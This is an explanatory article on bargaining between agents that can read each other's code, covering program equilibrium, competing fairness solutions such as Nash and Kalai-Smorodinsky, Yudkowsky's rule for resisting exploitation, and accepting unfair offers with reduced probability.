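# Resisting unfair demands when transparent bargainers disagree about fairness

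## Bargaining between agents that can read each other's code

Two parties face a bargaining problem when more than one deal would benefit them both and they prefer different ones. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which put the subject into mathematical form, gives the examples of a labor union negotiating with an employer and two states negotiating over trade.

Transparent bargainers are agents that can read each other's decision procedure, such as source code, before they act. This removes doubt about whether the other side will keep its word, but the two must still settle what to agree on. They may both want a deal and still disagree about what is fair, and then each can mistake the other's honest proposal for an attempt at exploitation. Game theorists and decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, building on a few standard concepts.

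### Splitting ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a split of 10 dollars and a responder accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, both get nothing. The payoffs without a deal, here (0, 0), are called the disagreement point. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which neither player can gain without the other losing. In this game, it consists of every split that hands out the full 10 dollars, including (9, 1) and (5, 5). A player's maximin payoff is the most they can guarantee themselves whatever the other does. Here it is zero for both, because the responder may reject everything and the proposer may offer nothing.

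Bargains often involve chance, so the theory also needs a way to value lotteries. A coin toss for 10 dollars pays 5 on average, but a cautious person may prefer 4 dollars for certain. Economists therefore represent a person's preferences with numbers called utilities, chosen so that the value of a lottery is its expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. For now, we assume one dollar is worth one unit of utility to everyone.

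The textbook responder accepts a single cent because it is better than nothing, and a proposer who expects this offers a cent. If the proposer can read the responder's program before making an offer, and cares only about his own payoff, he offers 1 dollar to a program that accepts anything from 1 dollar upward and 5 dollars to one that rejects everything below 5. The responder therefore benefits from having a demanding program. But the proposer may also have a program that offers 1 dollar no matter what it reads, and a responder who reads that program must choose between 1 dollar and nothing.

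### Agreements without an enforcer

The effect of reading each other's code is easiest to see in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 2; if only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so two players who meet once and cannot make binding commitments end up with 2 each, though both would prefer 3.

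*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes games in which each player submits a program that can read the text of the other player's program. Consider the program "if the other text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect". A player who faces it gets 3 by submitting the same text and at most 2 by submitting anything else, because the program then defects. Neither player gains by switching, so two copies of this program form an equilibrium in which both players cooperate. Nobody has to enforce the agreement, because each side's cooperation depends on the other's code. Ordinary life has rougher versions of this device. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* groups program equilibrium with other conditional commitments, including legal contracts, which bind each party on condition that the other is bound, and sellers' promises to match a competitor's price.

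Matching texts is a brittle test, because two programs that behave identically but differ by one character will defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead uses a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other program will cooperate with it. Although each FairBot's choice depends on the other's, two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem says that if a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". A proof of S would contain a proof that each FairBot cooperates, so both would cooperate by definition, and S would be true. Arithmetic can prove that conditional, so by Löb's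 theorem it can also prove S. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. This works even when the two FairBots are written in different programming languages, or when they search only proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their refinement, PrudentBot, cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against the unconditional cooperator, whose code shows that it will cooperate regardless.

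### Almost any deal can hold

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one outcome is clearly the cooperative one. But when two agents can share a surplus in many ways, it is not obvious what "cooperate" means, as *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes, and conditional programs do not define it.

Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain in equilibrium any outcome that the players' strategies can produce and that gives each player at least a floor payoff, the lowest to which the others can hold that player. (With two players who may randomize, this floor equals the maximin payoff.) Equilibrium alone can therefore leave many outcomes open. The construction extends the text-matching trick. Each program plays its part in the agreed outcome if all the texts match, and if one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player down to the floor. Nobody gains by deviating, because the agreed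 outcome already gives everyone at least that much.

The theorem covers lopsided deals as well as even ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates with probability 3/4. The first player expects 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, and the second expects 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5. The first player's maximin payoff is 2, so 2.25 is better than being punished, and the deal holds. The same deal with the roles swapped also holds, as does one in which the second player cooperates with probability 2/3, which leaves the first player with exactly 2. In the ultimatum game, where both maximin payoffs are zero, suitable programs can sustain any division of the 10 dollars.

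Later work has found settings where programs can sustain more outcomes and others where they can sustain fewer. Tennenholtz's programs randomize independently. Kalai and colleagues proved a version for correlated play, in which the players' random choices can depend on each other, according to the abstract of *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that simulate each other but skip the simulation with a small probability so that it eventually ends. These programs are easy to implement, but even with two players they sustain fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

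Transparency makes many deals possible but doesn't determine which one the agents reach. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) counts this among the main obstacles to cooperation through shared code, and notes that some of the new equilibria are much worse for some or all players than the outcome of the ordinary game. It proposes showing the agents only a single number that measures how similar their programs are. For a class of symmetric games (those in which the players could swap places without changing anything), and under certain conditions on the measure, the only Pareto-optimal equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff. However, few people would disagree about the fair outcome of a symmetric game anyway.

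### Two fair answers to one problem

Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 dollars to divide, but a creditor will seize anything Ben holds beyond 5 dollars, so any extra is worthless to him. Ann's payoff *a* can be anything from 0 to 10, Ben's payoff *b* can be anything from 0 to 5, and their sum cannot exceed 10. Without a deal, both get nothing. Both know all this, including each other's preferences.

One well-known rule for picking a deal is the Nash bargaining solution. It maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point (*d*₁, *d*₂):

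(*a* − *d*₁) × (*b* − *d*₂)

Here the disagreement point is zero, so the rule maximizes *a* × *b*. It gives each side 5 dollars, for a product of 25, compared with 24 for a 6–4 split.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975), starts with the most each side could get in any acceptable deal, which is 10 dollars for Ann and 5 for Ben. It then picks the point on the Pareto frontier where both sides get the same fraction of their best possible gain. Here that fraction is two thirds, so Ann gets 6.67 dollars and Ben gets 3.33.

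Both rules have principled justifications. Nash derived his from four requirements: the deal should waste nothing, symmetric problems should have symmetric answers, the units used to measure utility should not matter, and removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway should not change the choice. Ben can argue from these requirements that the answer should be 5–5. Without the creditor, the problem is symmetric and the answer is 5–5. The creditor only removes the deals in which Ben keeps more than 5 dollars, which nobody was going to choose, so the answer should stay the same.

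Ann can object to the last requirement, which Demuynck (2026) calls controversial in *Bargaining Solutions*. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace it with the requirement that neither side end up worse off when more deals become available and each side's best possible payoff stays the same. Suppose the only options are lotteries over three deals and the deals themselves, which are (10, 0), (6.67, 3.33) and (0, 5), with Ann's payoff listed first. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions then both choose (6.67, 3.33). If the other possible splits become available again, Ann loses no options and neither side's best payoff changes, yet the Nash solution cuts her share to 5 dollars. She might add that a 5–5 split gives Ben everything he could use but gives her only half of what she could use. Ben might reply that having a creditor is his bad luck and doesn't entitle Ann to another 1.67 dollars.

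Bargainers can disagree about which outcome is fair, and it is hard to see what further fact would settle the disagreement. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) discuss a game in which two players want to go to the same concert. If both choose Bach, the payoffs are (4, 1); if both choose Stravinsky, (2, 2); if they split up, (0, 0). Bach gives the larger total, Stravinsky gives more to whoever does worst, and a fair coin toss between the two gives the largest product of expected payoffs, with (3, 1.5). Stastny and colleagues call a difference over such principles normative disagreement. The hard cases are those in which both players can appeal to a principle that treats them impartially. Stastny and colleagues point out that this is not always possible, since a player who insists on (1, 11) over (15, 10) has no such principle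 to appeal to.

### Why "equal" has no fixed meaning

Giving both sides the same utility doesn't settle what is fair, because utilities have no common scale. Nash noted that if a utility function *u* correctly represents a person's preferences, then so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by four therefore changes none of their choices, but it can change what looks fair.

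In the concert game, a change of units reverses which outcome each principle favors. Multiply the second player's payoffs by four, so that Bach gives (4, 4) and Stravinsky gives (2, 8). The players' preferences are the same as before, but Stravinsky now has the larger total, 10 against 8, and Bach is better for whoever does worst, 4 against 2. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions disagree with each other, but neither has this problem. The new units multiply every Nash product by four, so the largest product is still the largest, and they cancel out of the fractions used in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

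Comparing the two sides' gains requires a further assumption, usually that money can serve as a common unit. It can if both parties can pay each other and each values money at a constant rate over the sums at stake. Nash found that in this case his solution gives both the same profit. He considered only cases in which neither side can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, which excludes threats. In a forum post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the FairBot paper, accepted that there is no canonical way to split utilities evenly. He instead assumed that each agent already has some notion of the fair outcome, and asked how such an agent should treat one whose notion differs.

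### Yield or refuse

Yudkowsky's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma above, played for four rounds by agents that know each other's code. If both always cooperate, the payoffs are (12, 12), and if both always defect, they are (8, 8). The first agent reads the second's code and finds that the second will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if the first cooperates in all four. That deal gives (9, 14), four times the payoffs of the lopsided bargain in the one-shot game. If the first agent refuses, the second defects in every round.

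Although 9 is better than 8 taken alone, the reader's own code is open too. If it accepts 9, other agents that know this have no reason to offer 12 and will offer only the lopsided deal. Yudkowsky calls an agent exploitable when it accepts less than its fair outcome while the other side gets more than theirs, and he considers it obvious that a rational agent should refuse such a deal. Offers could also fall below 9, because an agent that takes anything above its disagreement payoff invites an offer just above it, as with the responder who accepts a cent.

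Refusing unfair demands deters an opportunist, who can read in the other agent's code that the demand will fail, but it works badly against someone who believes the demand is fair. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing ten dollars. Ann's program rejects any deal that gives her less than 6.67 dollars, and Ben's rejects any that gives him less than 5. Each can cite a respectable principle, and each considers the other's demand unfair. The demands add up to 11.67 dollars, 1.67 more than is available, and because neither program will accept less, Ann and Ben both get nothing.

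## What it means to be exploitable

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (September 2013), Yudkowsky proposes that an agent may accept less than its fair share, as long as the other side also ends up with less than theirs. This way of resisting loses less than Ann's and Ben's flat refusals.

Taking the agent's fair point, N, as given, he sets two conditions:

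- The agent does worse than at N only if the other side also does worse than at N.
- If bargaining fails, the agent does worse than at the Nash equilibrium only if the other side does too.

The condition for failed bargaining rules out giving in to blackmail. Suppose talks have broken down and both agents expect a payoff of 8 from the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. One agent now demands 1 unit and threatens to destroy 3 units of the other's payoff, losing 1 unit himself in the process. If the victim gives in, the victim gets 7 and the blackmailer gets 9, which puts the victim below 8 and the blackmailer above it. If the victim refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the victim gets 5 and the blackmailer gets 7, both below 8. The condition therefore requires the victim to refuse, even when refusing means getting 5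 instead of 7.

### The four-round game

In Yudkowsky's four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the first agent considers (12, 12) fair. The table applies that standard to five possible outcomes.

| Payoffs over four rounds | How they arise | Would accepting them make the first agent exploitable? |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 8) | Both defect throughout: 4 × 2 each | No |
| (12, 12) | Both cooperate throughout: 4 × 3 each | No |
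| (9, 14) | Three rounds of cooperation, then the second agent defects alone: 9 + 0 and 9 + 5 | Yes |
| (11, 13) | Both cooperate throughout, then the first agent pays the second 1 unit | Yes |
| (10, 11) | A lottery over the first three outcomes | No |

Yudkowsky uses (11, 13) to represent a mild disagreement. The second agent sincerely thinks that (12, 12) favors the first agent too much and that (11, 13) would be fair. The first agent would lose only 1 unit by agreeing, but the second would gain 1 unit from its different view of fairness. Other agents would then have a reason to adopt the same view, or to pretend to.

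Yudkowsky doesn't explain how the agents could reach (11, 13), and they can't reach it in the four rounds without a side payment. The payoffs add up to 24 only if both agents cooperate in every round, and then each gets 12. Without payments, the most the second agent can get while the first gets 11 is about 12.67, from a lottery with a two-thirds chance of (12, 12) and a one-third chance of (9, 14). The argument works equally well with 12.67 in place of 13.

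The last deal, (10, 11), also requires a lottery. One that produces it has a 45% chance of full cooperation, a 20% chance of the lopsided deal and a 35% chance of defection throughout. Both agents prefer it to (8, 8). By the first agent's standard, both do worse than fair, and the second agent has lost 1 unit by insisting on a different standard. By the second agent's standard, both also do worse than fair, since the second gets 11 instead of 13 and the first gets 10 instead of 11. Neither agent has therefore rewarded the other for asking for too much, though each may still think the other did.

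The first agent loses 2 units compared with (12, 12), and the second loses 1. Yudkowsky accepts this because the deterrent depends on what the second agent loses. A deal of (10, 12) is a borderline case, since the second agent gets exactly the fair amount and neither gains nor loses from its demand. The first condition rules this deal out. This is useful in practice because an agent that breaks ties at the other side's expense would choose (10, 12) over (12, 12).

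### Why refuse 9 when the alternative is 8?

The case for refusing the lopsided deal rests on two premises and a conclusion about how to choose:

1. Other agents can predict which deals the agent will accept.
2. They offer whatever pays them most, given that prediction.
3. The agent's policy therefore affects the offers it receives, so the agent should compare whole policies rather than single responses.

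If the first agent's policy is to accept (9, 14), it earns 9, because others then offer nothing better. If the second agent knows that the first will refuse (9, 14), it chooses between 12 from a fair deal and 8 from no deal, so it offers (12, 12) and the first agent earns 12.

Suppose a fraction *q* of other agents predict the policy and respond to it, while the rest offer (9, 14) regardless. An agent that accepts gets 9 from both groups. One that refuses gets 12 from the first group and 8 from the second, or 8 + 4*q* on average. With these payoffs, refusing is better on average if *q* is more than one quarter, so the argument for refusing holds even if most agents don't respond, but fails if almost none do.

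Readable code does not guarantee that anyone will respond to it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit programs simultaneously. The programs can read each other, but each player must choose one based on beliefs about what the other will submit. In one example, two players use AI assistants to schedule a meeting. The first slot gives payoffs of (3, 1), the second (1, 3) and the third (1, 1), and both players get nothing if the assistants choose different slots. A program could demand its owner's favorite slot but yield to any program that demands the other slot unconditionally. If each player thinks the other is likely enough to submit this program, each submits one that unconditionally demands their own favorite slot, and both get nothing.

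The example supports part of the argument, since the proposer makes the demands because it expects the other side to yield. But it also shows that a policy of refusal leads to a better offer only if the proposer learns of the policy before deciding, or submits a program that responds to it.

Agents can also discover a partner's policy without reading its code. Stastny and colleagues tested learning agents that could switch to another principle of fairness when their partner's behavior suggested a different one. This flexibility made bargaining failures less common. However, when a partner accepted only a principle that penalizes inequality, an agent willing to follow either that principle or one that maximizes the total payoff ended up following the partner's. The result shows that an agent can benefit from being inflexible when its partner is flexible. The researchers fixed which principles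 each agent would accept, so they did not test whether agents become inflexible because they expect others to give in.

Some proposers clearly don't respond to incentives. In *Ultimatum Game* (2016), Yudkowsky gives the example of a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain. The farmer should accept the harvest, because refusing it would leave her hungry and wouldn't make the field yield more next year. Yudkowsky treats a robot that rejects every offer below $9 differently, at least if someone designed it. The robot won't change, but its designer may have built it expecting people to give in. Proposers who commit themselves in advance raise a harder version of this problem.

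Even a proposer who does respond to incentives may have other options. Suppose a seller thinks a buyer's price is unfairly low and agrees to sell only half as many paperclips at that price. With no other seller available, the buyer would do worse than in a fair trade. If he can buy the other half next door on the same terms, he gets all his paperclips at the low price, and the seller has deterred nothing. Yudkowsky therefore considers the other side's costs and other opportunities when judging its payoff.

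The step from incentives to policies is also open to dispute. An agent offered 9 can object that refusing cannot change an offer already made. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice will cause, so it accepts. An agent that follows evidential decision theory considers what its choice would be evidence for, but it also accepts because it already knows the offer. Yudkowsky instead favors logical decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that the proposer may already have worked out. The agent therefore considers how that procedure affected the offer, even after seeing it.

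Much of this dispute disappears when people write the programs in advance. The choice of program comes before the offer and helps cause it, so a follower of causal decision theory also has reason to write a program that refuses unfair offers (9, 14). The theories disagree when an agent can still change its mind after seeing the offer.

### Envy, spite and minimum demands

Resisting exploitation differs from envy, though an agent that turns down 9 in favor of 8 may look envious. An envious agent compares its own payoff with the other side's, while an agent testing for exploitation compares each side's payoff with that side's fair share. At (10, 11), the first agent might envy the second, but the second has not exploited it.

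The two comparisons can also differ in the other direction. By Ann's standard, a fair division of the 10 dollars gives her 6.67 and Ben 3.33. A 6–4 split leaves her with more than Ben, so she has nothing to envy, yet she gets less than her fair share and he gets more than his. The test for exploitation also doesn't require a common scale of utility. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten, his payoff and his fair share both grow tenfold, so the test gives the same result. This holds as long as the rule for picking the fair outcome doesn't depend on the units of utility, which is true of the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

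A spiteful agent wants the other side to lose and will give up some of its own payoff to make that happen, even if this has no effect on future offers. An agent that only wants to avoid exploitation does not value the other side's loss in itself. Evidence from human subjects suggests that people who reject low offers are not simply reacting to unequal outcomes. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that people are much more likely to accept 2 dollars out of 10 if they know that the experimenter barred the proposer from offering more. A person who just disliked unequal splits would have the same reason to reject the offer in both cases. Yudkowsky concedes, however, that human subjects cannot read each other's decision procedures, so one can still question whether their refusals are rational.

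A fixed minimum demand is simpler than either motive. Models of the ultimatum game often give the responder an acceptance threshold, as *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes. A responder with a threshold considers only her own payoff. With any threshold low enough to accept (10, 11), the first agent would also accept (11, 13), because 11 is more than 10. To accept (10, 11) but reject (11, 13), it must also consider the second agent's payoff.

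In work on FairBot, Barasz and colleagues use "unexploitable" differently, for an agent that never cooperates when its opponent defects. That definition concerns actions and requires no fair point. Applied to every round of the four-round game, it would rule out (10, 11) as well as (9, 14), since the agents' payoffs can differ only if one sometimes defects while the other cooperates.

### The missing fair point

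Whether a deal counts as exploitation depends on N. If the second agent thinks (9, 14) is fair, then accepting (12, 12) would make it exploitable by its own standard, because it would get less than 14 while the first agent got more than 9. Both agents can follow Yudkowsky's rule perfectly and still each regard the other as the exploiter.

Yudkowsky calls N "magical" and leaves it unspecified, though he hoped that a good way to implement it might later help identify it. An advantage of his approach is that an agent doesn't need to judge whether the other side is sincere. The agent responds the same way to a sincere believer in (11, 13) and to an opportunist who only claims to believe in it, and neither gains from the claim.

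Averaging the parties' views of what is fair would bring back the incentive problem. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky imagines three people who find a pie. Yancy thinks each should get a third, Zaire wants all of it, and Xannon wants to give equal weight to everyone's idea of fairness. Averaging Yancy's and Zaire's proposals would give Zaire two thirds of the pie, which rewards making the most extreme claim.

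Formal bargaining theory can supply candidates for N, but its usual requirements may be incomplete. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that a standard requirement of equal treatment ignores what each party could contribute on its own, even though the relative size of the parties' contributions seems to matter for fairness.

*Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post that formalizes Yudkowsky's idea, replaces the single fair point with a "fair set" for each player, which contains all the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. The procedure finds the outcomes that are in every player's fair set, then picks one where no switch to another outcome in this overlap would help one player without hurting another. An overlap always exists if each fair set meets a technical condition, which requires in part that, whatever the others do, the player has some response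 that leaves it feeling unexploited. This requirement rules out most fixed minimum demands. For example, a player in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma cannot insist on a payoff of 3, because an opponent who defects can limit its payoff to 2.

The procedure still depends on the players' standards of fairness. If each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma feels exploited whenever the other gets more, the overlap of their fair sets contains the outcomes in which both cooperate with the same probability, and the best of these is full cooperation. But if one player is content with any outcome in which it cooperates, the other may cooperate or defect, and the procedure does not determine which. A player's fair set may also include outcomes in which that player exploits others.

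Knowing how to resist exploitation therefore does little to settle how an agent should treat someone who cannot resist. A commenter on *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* considers a situation where Alice alone decides and Bob cannot punish her. The commenter feels that fairness should still matter to Alice, and suggests that it may belong in her preferences rather than in her bargaining strategy.

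Even after an agent has settled on N, the rule allows many responses. With N at (12, 12), the first agent can accept (10, 11), or it can reject every unfair deal and end up at (8, 8), because both agents do worse than fair in either case. Ann's and Ben's programs satisfy the rule by rejecting every unfair deal, and as a result neither Ann nor Ben gets any of the 10 dollars.

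## Accepting unfair offers with reduced probability

A responder can deter unfair demands by refusing them only some of the time, and she loses less this way than by always refusing. She can set the probability of refusal so that a proposer who asks for more than his fair share gets slightly less on average than he would from a fair offer.

### Deriving the probability

Let *F* be what the proposer would get from a deal the responder considers fair, *D* the larger payoff he demands, and *d* his disagreement payoff. If she accepts with probability *p*, he expects

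*pD* + (1 − *p*)*d*

She wants this to be less than *F*, which means that

*p* < (*F* − *d*) / (*D* − *d*)

The fraction is the proposer's gain from a fair deal divided by the gain he is asking for. The responder accepts with a probability just below this fraction because that is enough to deter him, and refusing more often would cost her money.

If there are 10 dollars to divide and an equal split is fair, *F* is 5 and *d* is 0. If the proposer offers 4 dollars, he demands 6 for himself, so she accepts with a probability just under 5/6, or 83%. He expects just under 5 dollars, and she averages about 3.33 dollars, whereas she would get nothing if she always refused. If he offers 1 dollar, she accepts with a probability just under 5/9, or 56%. He still expects just under 5 dollars, but she averages about 56 cents.

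In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the second agent offers (9, 14). The second agent's fair payoff is 12 and its disagreement payoff is 8, so the first agent accepts with a probability just under (12 − 8)/(14 − 8), or two thirds. The expected payoffs are about (8.67, 12), so the first agent gains only 0.67 over refusing. The rule preserves the most value when the disagreement is mild. If Ben considers 5–5 fair and Ann insists on 6.67 dollars, he can accept three quarters of the time. He then averages 2.50 dollars, and she expects no more than the 5 dollars he thinks she deserves.

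A proposer can use the same rule against a demanding responder. If her program rejects everything below 6 dollars, he can offer 6 with probability just under 5/6 and otherwise offer less, which she will reject. On average, she then gets just under 5 dollars and he gets about 3.33.

### From a comment to a novel

A commenter on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposed accepting the (11, 13) deal with 80% probability, which gives the second agent exactly 12 and the first 10.4. A reply pointed out that this is still exploitable, for the same reason as (10, 12). The remedy, also given in the discussion, is to leave the second agent with slightly less than 12.

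Yudkowsky later included the rule in *planecrash*, an online novel in which children learn it by dividing 12 jellychips. When one child proposes to keep 7 and give away 5, the other accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. For an 8-to-4 split, the probability is a little further below 6/8. The children's teachers stress that the refusals are not retaliation. The forum post *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which quotes the passage with 10 dollars in place of the 12 jellychips, says the rule is lenient because an unfair offer "could be an honest mistake". In 2024, Mikhail Samin restated the rule in a forum post and a paper and extended it to threats.

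The novel also shows how honest mistakes arise. In a later exercise, two children must solve a puzzle together before they can divide 12 jellychips, and one sometimes has to work much harder. Suppose the work is as bad as losing 3 jellychips for one child and 1 for the other. The total gain is 8, and splitting it equally means giving the first child 7 jellychips and the second 5. But the first child might think that someone who did three quarters of the work should get three quarters of the jellychips, or 9.

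If the second child favors equal gains, he accepts the demand for 9 with a probability just under 7/9, or 78%. He can ignore the effort the children have already put in, because refusing won't undo it. If they had negotiated before starting, a refusal would have spared the first child her effort. Her fair gain would have been 4, her demanded gain 6 and her disagreement payoff 0, so he would have accepted with a probability just under 2/3.

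### Why larger demands need a larger penalty

If the responder accepts with probability exactly *F*/*D*, the proposer averages 5 dollars whether he asks for 5, 6 or 9. A proposer who breaks such ties by choosing the option that is worst for the responder will therefore ask for all 10.

If the responder cuts the proposer's expected payoff by the same small amount for every unfair demand, say 1 cent, he has a reason to prefer the equal split. But a proposer who has already decided that an equal split is wrong would then expect 4.99 dollars whether he demanded 6 or 9. The responder would average 3.33 dollars in the first case and 0.55 in the second, so the penalty has to grow with the demand. Yudkowsky's 2013 post gives an example, a list of fallback deals that starts with (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). At each step, the agent making the list loses 2 units and the other side loses 1.

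The penalty slope, *k*, measures how fast the penalty grows. When the disagreement payoff is zero, the responder accepts with probability

*p* = (*F* − *k*(*D* − *F*)) / *D*

The proposer then expects *F* − *k*(*D* − *F*), so each extra dollar he demands lowers his expected payoff by *k* dollars. The table shows the results for an equal split of 10 dollars, with expected payoffs in dollars.

| Proposer demands | Acceptance, *k* = 0 | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Acceptance, *k* = 0.1 | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
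|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 83.3% | 5.00 | 3.33 | 81.7% | 4.90 | 3.27 |
| 7 | 71.4% | 5.00 | 2.14 | 68.6% | 4.80 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 5.00 | 1.25 | 58.8% | 4.70 | 1.18 |
| 9 | 55.6% | 5.00 | 0.56 | 51.1% | 4.60 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 50.0% | 5.00 | 0.00 | 45.0% | 4.50 | 0.00 |

A slope of 0.1 never costs the responder more than about 9 cents on these offers. It also partly protects her against mild spite, since it deters any proposer who would pay less than about 5 cents to cost her a dollar. Whether a slope this gentle is enough also depends on how many other responders give in to unfair demands.

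### Four ways to answer the same offers

The next table compares this rule with three simpler ones. Each cell gives the responder's expected payoff in dollars, followed by the proposer's.

| Responder's rule | Offer of 5 | Offer of 4 | Offer of 1 | Proposer's best offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 5.00, 5.00 | 4.00, 6.00 | 1.00, 9.00 | The smallest possible |
| Reject everything unfair | 5.00, 5.00 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5 |
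| Accept with probability equal to the share offered | 2.50, 2.50 | 1.60, 2.40 | 0.10, 0.90 | 5 |
| Reduced probability, *k* = 0.1 | 5.00, 5.00 | 3.27, 4.90 | 0.51, 4.60 | 5 |

Accepting everything earns the most on any given offer, but it leads proposers to offer next to nothing. The other three rules all make 5 dollars the proposer's best offer, but they differ in how much the responder loses by refusing offers. Accepting with a probability equal to the share offered is easy to remember, but a responder who does this refuses half of all fair offers. She could accept every fair offer and keep the rest of her rule, but she would still refuse an offer of 4 dollars 60% of the time, when refusing it a little over a sixth of the time is enough to deter it.

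A responder might also try to use her acceptance curve to get more than half. One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why she shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. A proposer who only maximizes his own average would then offer two thirds of the money. But she would accept that offer only 4/9 of the time, so she would average about 2.96 dollars, less than the 5 dollars she would get from an equal split. She could fix this by always accepting two thirds, but then she would be making the unfair demand. A proposer who follows the reduced-probability rule would meet it only some of the time and hold her average below 5 dollars.

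The rule earns the responder no more than flat refusal against a proposer who calculates correctly and has no view of his own about fairness, because he offers 5 dollars either way. Its advantage comes from proposers who won't offer 5. Another commenter on the same post raised the opposite worry, that a chance of acceptance tempts overoptimistic proposers to offer less when they would have respected a firm minimum. With a slope of 0.1, the responder gains 3.27 dollars from each proposer who would have offered 4 regardless, and loses 1.73 from each one who gambles on offering 4 instead of 5. The rule therefore does better than flat refusal unless there are nearly twice as many gamblers as stubborn proposers.

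### Making the gamble credible

Once the offer is made, a responder who cares only about money would rather accept 4 dollars than risk having to refuse it because of a die roll. If she rolls in private, she can accept every time and claim she was lucky. A proposer who expects this will treat her as someone who accepts everything.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the rule at work. An employee who ran the risk analytics team at a financial technology company wanted an accurate performance rating, and told the boss that the probability of staying would be 100% after the highest rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up 6, and the employee stayed. This shows that a boss who is used to working with probabilities may tolerate the method, but not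 that the method changed the rating. The post gives no estimate of what each rating was worth to the company, which the formula would require. One reader warned that in most workplaces the same move would permanently damage trust.

The employee rolled the die in private to avoid giving early notice of a departure, but had offered to make the roll verifiable by publishing a hash of a random seed. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who publishes the hash first and reveals the seed later can prove that the seed didn't change in between. But a responder who picks the seed alone can try several and keep one that leads to acceptance. To prevent this, the proposer can add a random number after seeing the hash, and they can compute the result from his number and her seed. Neither side can then choose the outcome, and the proposer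 can't find out in advance whether his offer will succeed.

A responder's track record is a weaker substitute for reading her program. If she follows the rule with a slope of 0.1, the chance that she accepts fifteen offers of 4 dollars in a row is about 5%, so a long run of acceptances is a sign of cheating. But distinguishing a slope of 0.1 from a slope of zero with reasonable confidence would take roughly two thousand such offers. An observer can therefore see fairly soon that a responder sometimes refuses, but he practically has to read her program to check a small penalty.

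### Estimating what the proposer stands to gain

The payoffs in the formula are the proposer's utilities, and dollars only stand in for them. The scale of his utilities cancels out of the ratio, but his attitude to risk doesn't. If he values money at its square root, so that 9 dollars is worth only three times as much to him as 1 dollar, the responder can accept a 4-dollar offer up to 91% of the time and the offer is still a bad gamble for him. If she calculates in dollars instead, she accepts only 83% of the time and refuses more often than she needs to.

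The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the proposer owes a debt of 8 dollars and has no use for any smaller sum. A fair 5 dollars is worth nothing to him, so he will demand 8 even if she accepts only 62% of the time. In utility terms, *F* equals *d*, so under the formula she should refuse. But both would do better with a different fair deal, such as a coin toss that gives him 8 dollars and her 2 on heads, and gives her all 10 on tails. She would average 6 dollars, and he would pay his debt half the time. If he still insisted on 8 dollars for certain, she could accept with a probability just under one half.

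The responder may also not know how much there is to divide. If she is offered 4 dollars out of 10, she should accept with probability just under 5/6. But if the total is 12, the proposer is keeping 8 when his fair share is 6, and she should accept with probability just under 3/4. If she can't tell which total is right, the lower probability is safe in both cases, though she loses some acceptable deals if the total is 10. If she knows nothing about the total, she can't recognize a fair offer. A proposer with readable code or open accounts can prove how much there is. She can then always accept offers proven to be fair, and accept unproven offers slightly less than half the time. A proposer who hides the total earns less than half of it on average, whatever it is, so he does better to reveal it and split it equally. This works only if he gets nothing from a refusal and values money at a constant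 rate.

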